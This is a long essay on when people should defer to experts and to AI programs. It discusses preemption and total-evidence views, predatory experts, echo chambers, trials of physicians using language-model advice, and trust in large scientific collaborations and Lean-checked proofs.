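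But the wide reading doesn't tell him when to do so, and he could abuse it by rejecting the authority of every doctor who disagreed with him. Bokros tentatively suggests that the patient should give up his opinion of the doctor if he had thought it more likely that he was wrong about her than that her claim was true. Suppose he was 0.99 confident that she was the better judge and 0.999999 confident that he shouldn't take 4,000 pills an hour. By his own estimate, there was a 1 in 100 chance that he had misjudged her but only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the prescription was right, so he should stop deferring to her about the pills. Bokros admits that the patient's own evidence about pills therefore has an indirect influence, because it helps him decide whom to believe.

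The rule works for the pills but has the same fault as Hume's maxim about miracles, which gave the wrong answer about the winning lottery ticket. If the doctor reads out the nine-digit serial number on the patient's pacemaker, he should distrust her reading by this rule, because the chance of that particular number was far below 1 in 100. As with the ticket, he should compare the chance that her claim is true with the chance that she would make this very claim falsely. If doctors prescribe 4,000 pills by mistake once in 10,000 consultations, a mistake is still about 100 times as likely as a correct prescription.

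This comparison also suggests that he should ask the doctor to repeat the dose before he changes his opinion of her. She may have meant to say "four", or he may have misheard her, and neither mistake would show that she is a bad doctor.

### Competent people who abuse trust

Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises a new objection to both the original and modified versions of preemption. A predatory expert is competent in a field and uses that standing as cover for abuse within it. Her main example is Larry Nassar, a team doctor for USA Gymnastics for almost two decades, who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women under the pretence of treating them. If questioned, an abusive doctor would simply repeat the lie. Nassar was sentenced in 2018 to up to 175 years in prison.

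Suppose a doctor who is assaulting a patient tells her that he is performing a standard procedure. Whether a procedure is standard is a medical question, so on Grundmann's view the doctor's word seems to replace her medical reasons for doubting it. Lackey concludes that she would be rationally required to believe that he was not assaulting her, which is a very strong reason to reject the view.

Hexsel answers that preemption applies only when a patient learns what the doctor really believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he says. Hexsel admits that this may be too easy, since the patient can't know what the doctor believes, and gives a better answer based on ordinary knowledge of how abusers behave. An honest doctor and an abuser would both say that the procedure was standard, so saying it is no evidence that the doctor is honest. The patient can then use her own reasons again, including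 medical ones.

This is a good answer for a patient who already has some ground for suspicion. Without such a ground, it would apply to every doctor, because a dishonest doctor would imitate almost anything an honest one said. Many of Nassar's patients had strong evidence in his favour. Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, quotes one woman whose mother attended all her appointments as a minor, and notes that coaches and colleagues who thought highly of Nassar regularly sent him patients. The opinions of others, on which Grundmann relies heavily, favoured Nassar. The total evidence view does better in one respect, because it always lets a patient count her own sense that something is wrong. But a child who weighed that feeling against the word of every adult she trusted might still have believed him.

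Jäger responds by revising his definition of an authority. He had required an authority to be able to help people find out what they want to know, which Nassar could do. He now also requires the person to use this ability reliably. By this standard Nassar was a real expert but a false authority, because he deceived his patients about which treatments were appropriate. This seems a fair description of what Nassar did, but it gives patients no new way to recognise a false authority, which Jäger himself says is often hard.

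Jäger's classification does help explain why different checks catch different people. Quacks lack competence but believe they have it. His examples include Rasputin, the healer at the last Russian tsar's court. Charlatans, such as the impostor Frank Abagnale, don't believe in their own competence. Checking someone's qualifications can expose both, while looking for signs of lying is little use against a sincere quack. Predatory experts are qualified, so checking their qualifications only makes them look safer. Some false authorities never asked to be trusted. Students often consulted the philosopher Uma Narayan, an Indian professor at a Western university, about Indian novels and goddess worship, which were far outside her field.

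False authorities can mislead many people at once. In 2021, an Austrian politician recommended ivermectin, a drug used mainly to deworm livestock, as a remedy for Covid-19. According to Jäger, people bought so much of it that for several weeks there was none left for horses, and the media reported serious poisonings.

### Communities that choose the authorities

People can also learn from their community whom to trust. Under Zagzebski's test, someone is an authority for a person who conscientiously judges that she will do better by believing him. Lackey objects that this test is easy to pass in a white supremacist group. Someone who grew up in the group will judge its leaders by beliefs that came from the group, and the more isolated the group is, the less likely she is to find fault with them.

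In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen describes communities whose shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders. Members of these echo chambers may hear plenty of criticism but have learned to discount it, so they depend too much on approved insiders. Nguyen builds on the work of Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, and notes that the process strikingly resembles some accounts of cult indoctrination.

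Grundmann's appeal to other experts fails in such a community if members trust only experts who agree with the leader. Lackey says that her own view escapes the problem because beliefs based on weighing evidence are only as rational as the evidence for them. But it doesn't escape so easily, because a member's evidence may consist largely of what other members have told her, and she can weigh it carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (Begby 2022) argues that echo chambers need not result from irrationality in their members. Still, on the total evidence view, a member who finds an outsider kind or truthful has evidence against what she has learned, which preemption tends to exclude. Lackey adds that someone who has relied entirely on an authority is badly placed if she later rejects him, because she has had no reason to collect evidence of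 her own.

### Critics discredited in advance

Leaders who know that their followers will hear criticism can prepare them for it. Endre Begby noticed that speakers often say something of the form "my opponents will tell you that *q*, but I say *p*", which he calls evidential preemption. In 2015, for example, the American television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, and then gave his own explanation. Unlike Zagzebski's preemption, which concerns the listener's own reasons, Begby's concerns other people's testimony.

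Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, argues that when a speaker warns listeners about what critics will say, the warning can make it rational to disregard those critics. A listener who is justified in believing a speaker is generally also justified in assuming that the speaker has properly considered the evidence, including what the critics will say. And because the speaker has predicted the criticism, hearing it is no surprise and should hardly change the listener's mind.

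Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies with an example in which a man asks a passer-by for the time. She says it is 2 PM, but warns him that others may say 4 PM. He should now trust her less than if she had just said "2 PM", because she has told him that other people disagree. Suppose a speaker and a critic are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The speaker's word alone makes a claim 80 percent likely to be true. If she adds that this critic will deny it, the probability should fall to 50 percent immediately. Begby is right that hearing the critic later should then change nothing, but only because the listener has already taken the disagreement into account.

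Butzer thinks that warnings like O'Reilly's work mainly on people who already trust the speaker more than the critics. Thomas Kelly, another critic of Begby, imagines two equally good experts who each warn against the other. A coin toss decides which one a listener meets first, and siding with that expert for that reason would be absurd. Begby agrees about that case but thinks a warning can work when the listener has good reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the critic. Butzer answers that even then the listener should become slightly less confident on learning that the critic disagrees.

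Butzer sets aside speakers who attack their critics' honesty or competence, as happens in Nguyen's echo chambers. Such an attack can be good evidence. If a reliable doctor warns a patient that a company pays certain people to praise a useless supplement, the patient should give their praise much less weight. A quack can also say that the doctors who criticise him are paid to do so. Both claim that the people they accuse would say the same thing whether or not it was true, which is also how Hexsel's patient reasons about the abusive doctor. A follower whose leader says that outsiders will call him a fraud can therefore ask whether outsiders say this about every leader or mostly about frauds. This may be hard to find out when she can ask only other followers.

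Butzer ends his article by predicting that Begby will have much to say in reply and assuring readers that any defence Begby offers will fail. By Butzer's own argument, this assurance gives readers no reason to ignore the reply.

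## Trials of physicians advised by a more accurate program

In the cases so far, the doctor was the better judge and the patient had to decide how far to follow her. Researchers have recently put doctors in the patient's position by giving them advice from computer programs that outperform them on the same written cases. The doctors could weigh the advice against their own opinions, as they should on the total evidence view. If they had simply copied the program's answers, as they should on the preemption view when the adviser is an authority, they would have scored roughly what the program scored on its own.

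### A program that nobody knew was better

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, a large language model (a program that answers written questions in ordinary prose). For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

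Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so access to it closed only about a ninth of the gap between unaided physicians and the program.

The physicians may have stubbornly overruled a better judge, but their scores have other possible explanations. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own, so some of them may never have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92 percent. They also could not have known about that score, because the graders marked the program's answers alongside theirs. Zagzebski asks people to defer only to someone they conscientiously judge to be better placed than themselves. Few physicians had grounds for that judgment about a chatbot in 2023, and eight of these 50 had never used one.

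### Hotel reviews and birds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, with participants who included doctors, students and online workers. On average, people with a program did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair usually beat both when the people were the better judges, but usually did worse than the program when the program was better.

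Two of the experiments shared a design and used programs that were right 73 percent of the time. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the program, so they would have done better by copying it. In the other, people identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the program. They did better together than either did alone, so the people must often have known when they were wrong and the program was right. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

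If so, Lackey's advice to follow the expert except when certain that the expert is wrong works best for people who hardly need an expert, because those who would gain most from following one seem to be the worst at judging when the expert is wrong.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once programs are consistently better than physicians at tasks such as diagnosis, having physicians correct them is likely to make care worse. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, disagreed, asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). His question doesn't quite answer their argument, which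 was about thinking rather than hands-on care. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI, and that the authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

A better objection is that nearly all the pooled experiments used the same arrangement, in which a person received the program's output and then made the final decision. Other arrangements might work better.

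### Seventy clinicians and a second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the cases and marking scheme of the 2024 trial but gave GPT-4 instructions that changed how physicians worked with it. The physician and the program each analysed the case, and the program then produced a table of their agreements and disagreements, with a short critique of every diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the program's analysis before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first and could then revise.

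Physicians who saw the program's analysis before answering averaged 85 percent. Those who answered before seeing it averaged 75 percent, which rose to 82 percent after they saw it and revised their answers. The program alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the physicians' scores with its help, although a trial of this size could easily miss a gap of a few points. So physicians who keep weighing their own judgment can come close to a better adviser's score, at least when somebody sets out the disagreements for them. When physicians revised their answers, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

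The program's opinion also depended on the physician's. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the program's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did in 48 percent of the cases where the program had received the physician's answers first, but in only 3 percent of the others. Agreement from a program that has already seen the physician's answers is therefore not independent confirmation of them.

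*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists two further trials that measured all three scores. One was about managing patients' care. In the other, physicians worked on difficult published cases and tried to include the right diagnosis in a list of ten.

| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with program | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
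| Diagnosis, 70 physicians (2026) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Managing care, 92 physicians (2025) | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Difficult cases, 20 physicians (2025) | 44% | 52% | 59% |

The physicians never beat the program, but how close they came varied a great deal. Peng Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), which covered 52 clinical studies. Programs helped clinicians, especially junior ones, but a clinician using a program rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the program alone. There is still little evidence on language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, could pool only two trials with scores of this kind. The average gain was about 5 points, but they calculated that a new trial might find anything from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain.

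### Errors planted in the advice

People who rely too much on a program will follow its advice even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test for it in the summer of 2025 among 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

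Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores in the three cases that contained none, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the other three.

With the flawed advice, the physicians still got the leading diagnosis right in 76 percent of cases. If each planted error changed that diagnosis, someone who copied every recommendation would have scored at most 50 percent. The physicians therefore seem to have used their own judgment to avoid the program's errors quite often, which is the best evidence in these trials for weighing one's own reasons alongside the advice.

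Following a planted error was not necessarily irrational either. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines cognitive deference as giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. On its account, whether deference is reasonable depends on how good the recommendation is and what reasons the clinician has to accept it. These physicians may have had good grounds for trusting ChatGPT and no way of knowing it had been tampered with, rather like the patient who trusted the impostor with diplomas. The researchers also chose how often the advice would be wrong, so the trial cannot show whether the physicians' level of reliance on ChatGPT would be excessive in ordinary use. It also cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none, because every physician was offered advice.

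Orson Xu and colleagues asked nearly 800 laypeople, medical students and physicians to diagnose skin conditions with a program that explained its answers. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the program was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations help laypeople overall only if the program is right more than about 62 percent of the time. Experienced physicians mostly held steady when the program was wrong, but even they deferred to it more if they saw its answer before forming their own.

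In Everett's trial, however, the physicians who saw the program's analysis first made better final decisions, so the previous result may not be a reason to let physicians answer first. The two results are compatible because greater deference helps when the advice is good and does harm when it is bad.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations helped 101 radiologists tell good advice from bad. Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised their accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no advice. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, meant to keep a doctor's mind open, made no clear difference, and radiologists who saw one adopted its first item in well over half of the cases where that item was wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed wrong advice about 30 percent of the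 time. The gain may have come from better advice rather than from the explanations, since GPT-4 was right more often when it produced the reasoning, and the advantage was no longer significant in cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. Explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations failed to expose a program's bias.

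### What the scores can say about preemption

Lackey answered the track record argument by saying that nobody loses by weighing a better judge's opinion correctly. The trials show that many people don't do this, even when they are highly trained and working in their own field. This makes preemption more attractive as a practical rule for people who know a program is better than they are. But Lackey's point still stands, because people's mistakes in weighing reasons don't show that the reasons should count for nothing.

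The trials also favour preemption because the program and the physician read the same written case, so the physician had no evidence that was unavailable to the program. Grundmann holds that an expert's word can replace a layperson's reasons only if the layperson has no such extra evidence. Doctors often do have it at a bedside, where they can notice that the patient is limping or smells of alcohol.

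These trials graded physicians' answers but not their confidence in them, so they would miss cases like that of the patient whose own opinion should affect only how confident she is in her doctor's answer, not which answer she accepts. They also can't show whether a physician who adopted the program's answer set her own reasons aside or weighed them and found the program's answer stronger. In a better trial, researchers would tell physicians the program's record, ask some to adopt its answers and others to weigh them against their own reasons, and record how confident each physician was.

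### Lange's four conditions

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that preemption is a worse policy toward programs than toward human experts. He says that users who know a program's impressive record may assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. Programs also give fewer signs of trouble than people do, such as hesitation or self-doubt. A doctor who drops her own reasons and adopts a program's unexplained verdict may also end up with no medical reasons at all.

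Lange therefore holds that a program's output should add to the user's reasons. The user should withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the program.
2. There is evidence that the program is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or program disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the program plausibly did not consider.

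Otherwise, the user should defer. Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it is close to Grundmann's version of preemption, which also lets laypeople use evidence that the expert lacked.

The conditions are sensible but would have done little to help the physicians in Pakistan. The cases were ordinary diagnostic problems, and the physicians had no extra evidence about the patients. They could discover that the program kept making errors only by recognising some of them or by finding a reference source that contradicted it, and a physician who could do either hardly needed the conditions.

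For the fourth condition, Lange suggests either weighing the new reason against the program's output or giving the program that reason and asking again. Bokros had likewise advised the amateur detective to take his evidence to the inspector. Everett's finding about overlapping diagnoses suggests withholding one's own conclusion when giving the program the new evidence.

Lange also expects the conditions to preserve doctors' skills, because doctors have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. That depends on whether they actually stay alert. Medical Economics mentions evidence that endoscopists became less proficient after working with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

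### Whether a program can be an authority

All this assumes that a program can be an epistemic authority. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some can. On the functional account that Lange attributes to him, an authority is someone or something in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. A program can meet that condition whether or not it has beliefs or intends to tell anyone anything. Lange agrees, and thinks that a definition of authority that requires beliefs is faulty. Zagzebski's principles would need rewording, since they tell people to adopt what the authority believes. Bokros's rules would need almost no rewording, because they require only a number between 0 and 1, which a program can supply.

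Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini concede less, arguing in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot be experts and can have only a weak kind of authority, in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models lack even that, because something that cannot take responsibility or be held accountable cannot be an epistemic authority.

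Diagnostic scores cannot settle this dispute, because both sides could agree on how accurate a program is. Mizrahi's requirement seems too strong if authority depends on who is better placed to get a question right. Evelyn only overheard the directions to the Sears Tower, so she could not hold the passer-by to any promise. She still had as much reason as Morris to believe the directions. But accountability gives advisers a reason to be careful, and it gives the people they mislead someone to complain to. Axios reports that the question of who would be liable for an AI's medical errors remains largely unaddressed.

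## A physics paper with 99 authors and trust in science

For many scientific papers, it is hard to find anyone who could answer for the whole. In 1983 *Physical Review Letters* published a three-and-a-half-page paper with 99 authors on how often a beam of high-energy light produces charmed particles, which contain a type of quark called the charm quark and decay almost at once. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig used this paper to argue that much scientific knowledge rests on evidence that no single person has.

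William Bugg, a physicist at the University of Tennessee and one of the 99, described the work to Hardwig. The experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. The West Coast group, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years, or about six for each charm event.

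Nobody could live long enough to do the experiment alone, and the work would be outdated long before it was finished, since Bugg expected another group to have a better technique within three years. One person would also have lacked the necessary expertise. All the authors were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results had called for it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Many of the authors would not even have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper.

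### Who knows the result

Hardwig describes the structure of such knowledge as a chain. In a simplified version of the charm experiment, it might look like this:

- A knows how intense the beam was.
- B knows how many charmed particles the photographs show.
- C takes A's word for the intensity and works out how much light passed through the chamber.
- D takes B's and C's word for their figures and calculates how often the light produces charmed particles.
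- E reads D's result.

Hardwig gives two possible answers to the question of who knows the result if nobody else has all the evidence. One is that D and E know it, although they lack most of the evidence and perhaps don't fully understand the result. The other is that only the group of five knows it, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, though he thinks the second may be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it and understands it. He grants that a brave philosopher could also say that nobody knows the result, and that large experiments never produce knowledge.

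The first answer is less strange than Hardwig suggests. Morris knew where the Sears Tower was on a stranger's word. Hardwig resists the comparison because he thinks an expert's word is no evidence for what the expert says. He argues that discovering that an expert has evidence for a claim doesn't make the case for it any stronger. That is true from the expert's point of view, and anyone who already had her evidence would be counting it twice if they added her word to it. But E starts with none of the evidence, and D's report makes the result far more probable given what E knows, which is all that most people mean by evidence. Hardwig is more convincing when he adds that E's reasons depend on other people's, since D's honesty doesn't help E if A made up the intensity.

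The second answer requires an account of what it is for a group to know something. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has suggested that a group believes a claim when its members jointly commit themselves to treating it as the group's view, whatever each of them privately thinks. The 99 authors did something similar. A few people wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about the analysis and how to present it. But such a commitment gives the group a position, and Hardwig needs the group to have evidence. The intensity of the beam and the count from the photographs support the result only when somebody puts them together, and that person must take a colleague's word for at least one of them. So even if we say that the group knows the result, its members still need to trust one another.

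### Character and incentives

In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig turned to mathematics, where anyone can in principle check a proof with pencil and paper. The Bieberbach conjecture, which dates from 1916, concerns functions of the form

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that never take the same value twice inside the circle of radius 1. It holds that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. Louis de Branges proved it in 1984, in a book-length manuscript that few colleagues wanted to read, partly because he had announced mistaken proofs of other results before. Walter Gautschi tested a crucial inequality on a computer for de Branges. Richard Askey recognised that he and George Gasper had already proved it, and a seminar in Leningrad spent weeks working through the rest.

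Other mathematicians mostly accepted the result on their word. Such trust is common even among specialists. Lance Fortnow, who studies how hard problems are for computers, admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his own field. He writes that "sometimes you have to trust the authors".

Hardwig concluded that anyone who relies on a colleague's result needs the colleague to be truthful, competent, careful and aware of the limits of her own knowledge. Most of these are traits of character, so scientific knowledge depends partly on scientists' character. Cases of fraud show what happens when scientists lack these traits. In one of the best-known cases from those years, colleagues caught John Darsee, a heart researcher at Harvard, inventing data in 1981. One of his papers included a family tree in which a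 17-year-old had four children, the eldest aged eight. Darsee had dozens of co-authors, and most of them had noticed nothing.

American Scientist's *Scientists Reflect about Ethics and Trust* (2021) supports a similar view with a project that asked 1,100 scientists about the virtues that research requires. The answers are weaker evidence of what scientists do than of what they admire, since even a scientist who fabricated data, as Darsee did, could presumably have described those virtues well.

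Michel Blais, in a 1987 reply to Hardwig's first paper, argued that self-interest is enough to keep scientists honest, so trust in science needn't rest on their virtue. Scientists deal with one another repeatedly, and one who is caught cheating loses everyone's cooperation. Suppose that an undetected fake advances a scientist's career by one unit and exposure sets it back by 20. Faking is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. The chance may well be lower than that because, as Hardwig points out, scientists don't repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems fishy. Incentives should therefore be a strong deterrent to faking a cure for diabetes but a weak one to faking the hundredth paper on a minor enzyme, which other researchers may still build on.

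Good character alone doesn't make a result reliable either, at least in a team of 99. Suppose each author is 99 percent likely to have done their share honestly and well. If their failures are independent and any one of them would spoil the result, the chance that the result is sound is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 percent. If colleagues catch nine out of ten failures, the chance rises to about 91 percent. Blais was therefore right that philosophers who talk only about virtue leave out most of what makes a large experiment reliable. But checking also depends on character, because somebody has to be willing to report an error that would embarrass the whole team.

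### What outsiders are trusting

Rolin's *Trust in Science* distinguishes trust within research groups, trust within a scientific community, and society's trust in that community. A member of the public cannot find out whether 99 physicists are conscientious, and neither can most scientists in other fields. Philosophers have therefore looked for features of science as a whole that could make it worthy of an outsider's trust.

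Helen Longino's answer is that criticism can correct for researchers' background assumptions. These assumptions affect what a researcher takes the data to show, and she is unlikely to notice those that all her colleagues share. Longino argues that a community can correct for them if it has public forums for criticism, changes its views in response, judges by shared standards and takes every qualified person seriously, whatever their social position. The historian Naomi Oreskes builds on this in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). One of her examples is Edward Clarke, a Harvard physician who argued in 1873 that higher education would damage women's fertility because the body had only a limited amount of energy. Many educated men found this convincing. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women then practising medicine in America, collected evidence from women themselves and showed that Clarke had little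 evidence for his claim.

Clarke's theory is a good reason to ask who was missing when experts agreed. It is harder to say how much variety is enough, or which kind matters. A dispute over the intensity of a particle beam probably needs people trained in different laboratories more than people of different sexes. Outsiders also rarely see whether a community has answered its critics' objections or the critics have just stopped raising them.

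Torsten Wilholt thinks that trust also depends on conventions about error. His starting point is the argument from inductive risk, which Richard Rudner gave its classic form in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. If F is the cost of wrongly accepting a hypothesis and M the cost of wrongly rejecting it, one should accept it only when its probability is above

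F / (F + M)

The threshold is 99 percent if wrongly calling a drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, and 50 percent if the two possible mistakes about the buckles are equally bad.

Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis. He thought they could report how probable it is and let doctors and buckle manufacturers decide what to do. The charm experiment shows why this is difficult. The physicists had to decide which photographs to count before they could calculate anything, and only 37 of their 47 events passed all the tests they had set for a genuine charm decay. Stricter tests would have excluded more false decays but also more real ones. A reader can't undo the physicists' choice of tests without going back to the photographs.

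If all scientists made such choices by their own values, nobody could interpret a result without knowing its authors' values. Wilholt argues that conventions solve this problem. When a field uses the same threshold, such as the rule that chance alone should produce a positive result no more than 5 percent of the time, readers know roughly what risk of error they are taking. A scientist who quietly departs from the convention breaks their trust, even with good motives. He cites research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen. A 2005 review found that 94 of 104 government-funded studies reported effects from low doses, compared with none of 11 industry-funded ones. Some of the industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen.

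The main weakness of relying on conventions is that the 5 percent rule didn't stop anyone from choosing those rats. Conventions may also suit researchers better than the public. A high standard of proof saves toxicologists from chasing false alarms, but people who drink from the bottles might prefer to hear about a possible danger sooner.

In 2011, Elizabeth Anderson proposed that laypeople assess those who speak on a question by checking whether they have relevant training and publish in the field, whether they have financial interests or a record of misleading people, and whether they answer criticism or keep repeating refuted claims. She also proposed checking whether most of the relevant experts agree. She thought that anyone with a secondary education and internet access could do this for climate change in a short time.

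These tests are sensible, and a layperson can apply them without judging the science. But earlier cases show their limits. Nassar would have passed the test of credentials, and someone in an echo chamber has learned to read consensus as a sign of conspiracy. The test of consensus also requires an established community to consult, which climate science has but research on AI risk may not.

### Conclusions their authors don't believe

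Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright give readers even less reason to trust a single paper. The title of their 2021 article states their thesis: *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors*. They think the conclusions of research papers should not be held to a rule that philosophers often defend, that people should assert only what they know or at least believe with good reason. New ideas at the frontier of a science mostly turn out to be wrong, and the members of a large team may disagree about what their data show.

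A physicist might have data that point to a new particle but privately expect the signal to vanish, as many such signals have before. Her colleagues would still want her to publish the conclusion her data support so that they can test it. If so, Hardwig's chain can fail at the first step, because E can't learn from D's paper that D knows the result when D, like this physicist, doesn't even believe it.

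This does not excuse Darsee, since the argument is about conclusions and he invented data, but it does change what an outsider should conclude from one paper. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. They detect 80 percent of the true ones, and 5 percent of the false ones appear true by chance. They will announce 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so a single positive result is only 64 percent likely to be right, even though everyone has been honest and followed the convention. If a second, independent study also finds the effect, the figure rises to about 97 percent. Outsiders therefore do better to trust reviews and textbooks, whose authors are trying to say what is true. Newspapers mostly report single papers, and few of their readers suspect that a paper's authors may think its conclusion is probably false.

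### Two proofs checked by a machine

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. OpenAI released another about four hours later. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows of a small table are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, too, the two differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no similar shortcut. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with *n* rows, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

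2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*.

An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Zhang (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that no mathematician had yet checked the whole proof by hand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) admitted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he understood little of the techniques so far, but he accepted the result because Lean certifies proofs to a much higher standard than journals normally require.

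Hardwig wrote that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If nobody had yet followed the whole proof, this chain ended with a computer program. His second answer then faces as serious a problem as his first, because no member of the group had understood the evidence either.

A Lean proof spells out every step in code, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules. The author's honesty, care and reputation no longer matter. If de Branges could have submitted his proof in this form, his earlier mistakes would not have put anyone off. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) observes that mathematics also has few referees able and willing to check long, specialised proofs. If a machine checked the proofs, referees would be free to judge whether a theorem is worth publishing.

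Somebody still has to make sure that Lean has checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any solution of *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone might easily write it in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove that version, but a different mistake can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and in about 38 of those 290 the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

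How hard a statement is to check depends on its definitions. One recent formal proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the theory of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. VP ≠ VNP should be much easier to check, since it mainly requires defining the permanent and what counts as a calculation by addition and multiplication.

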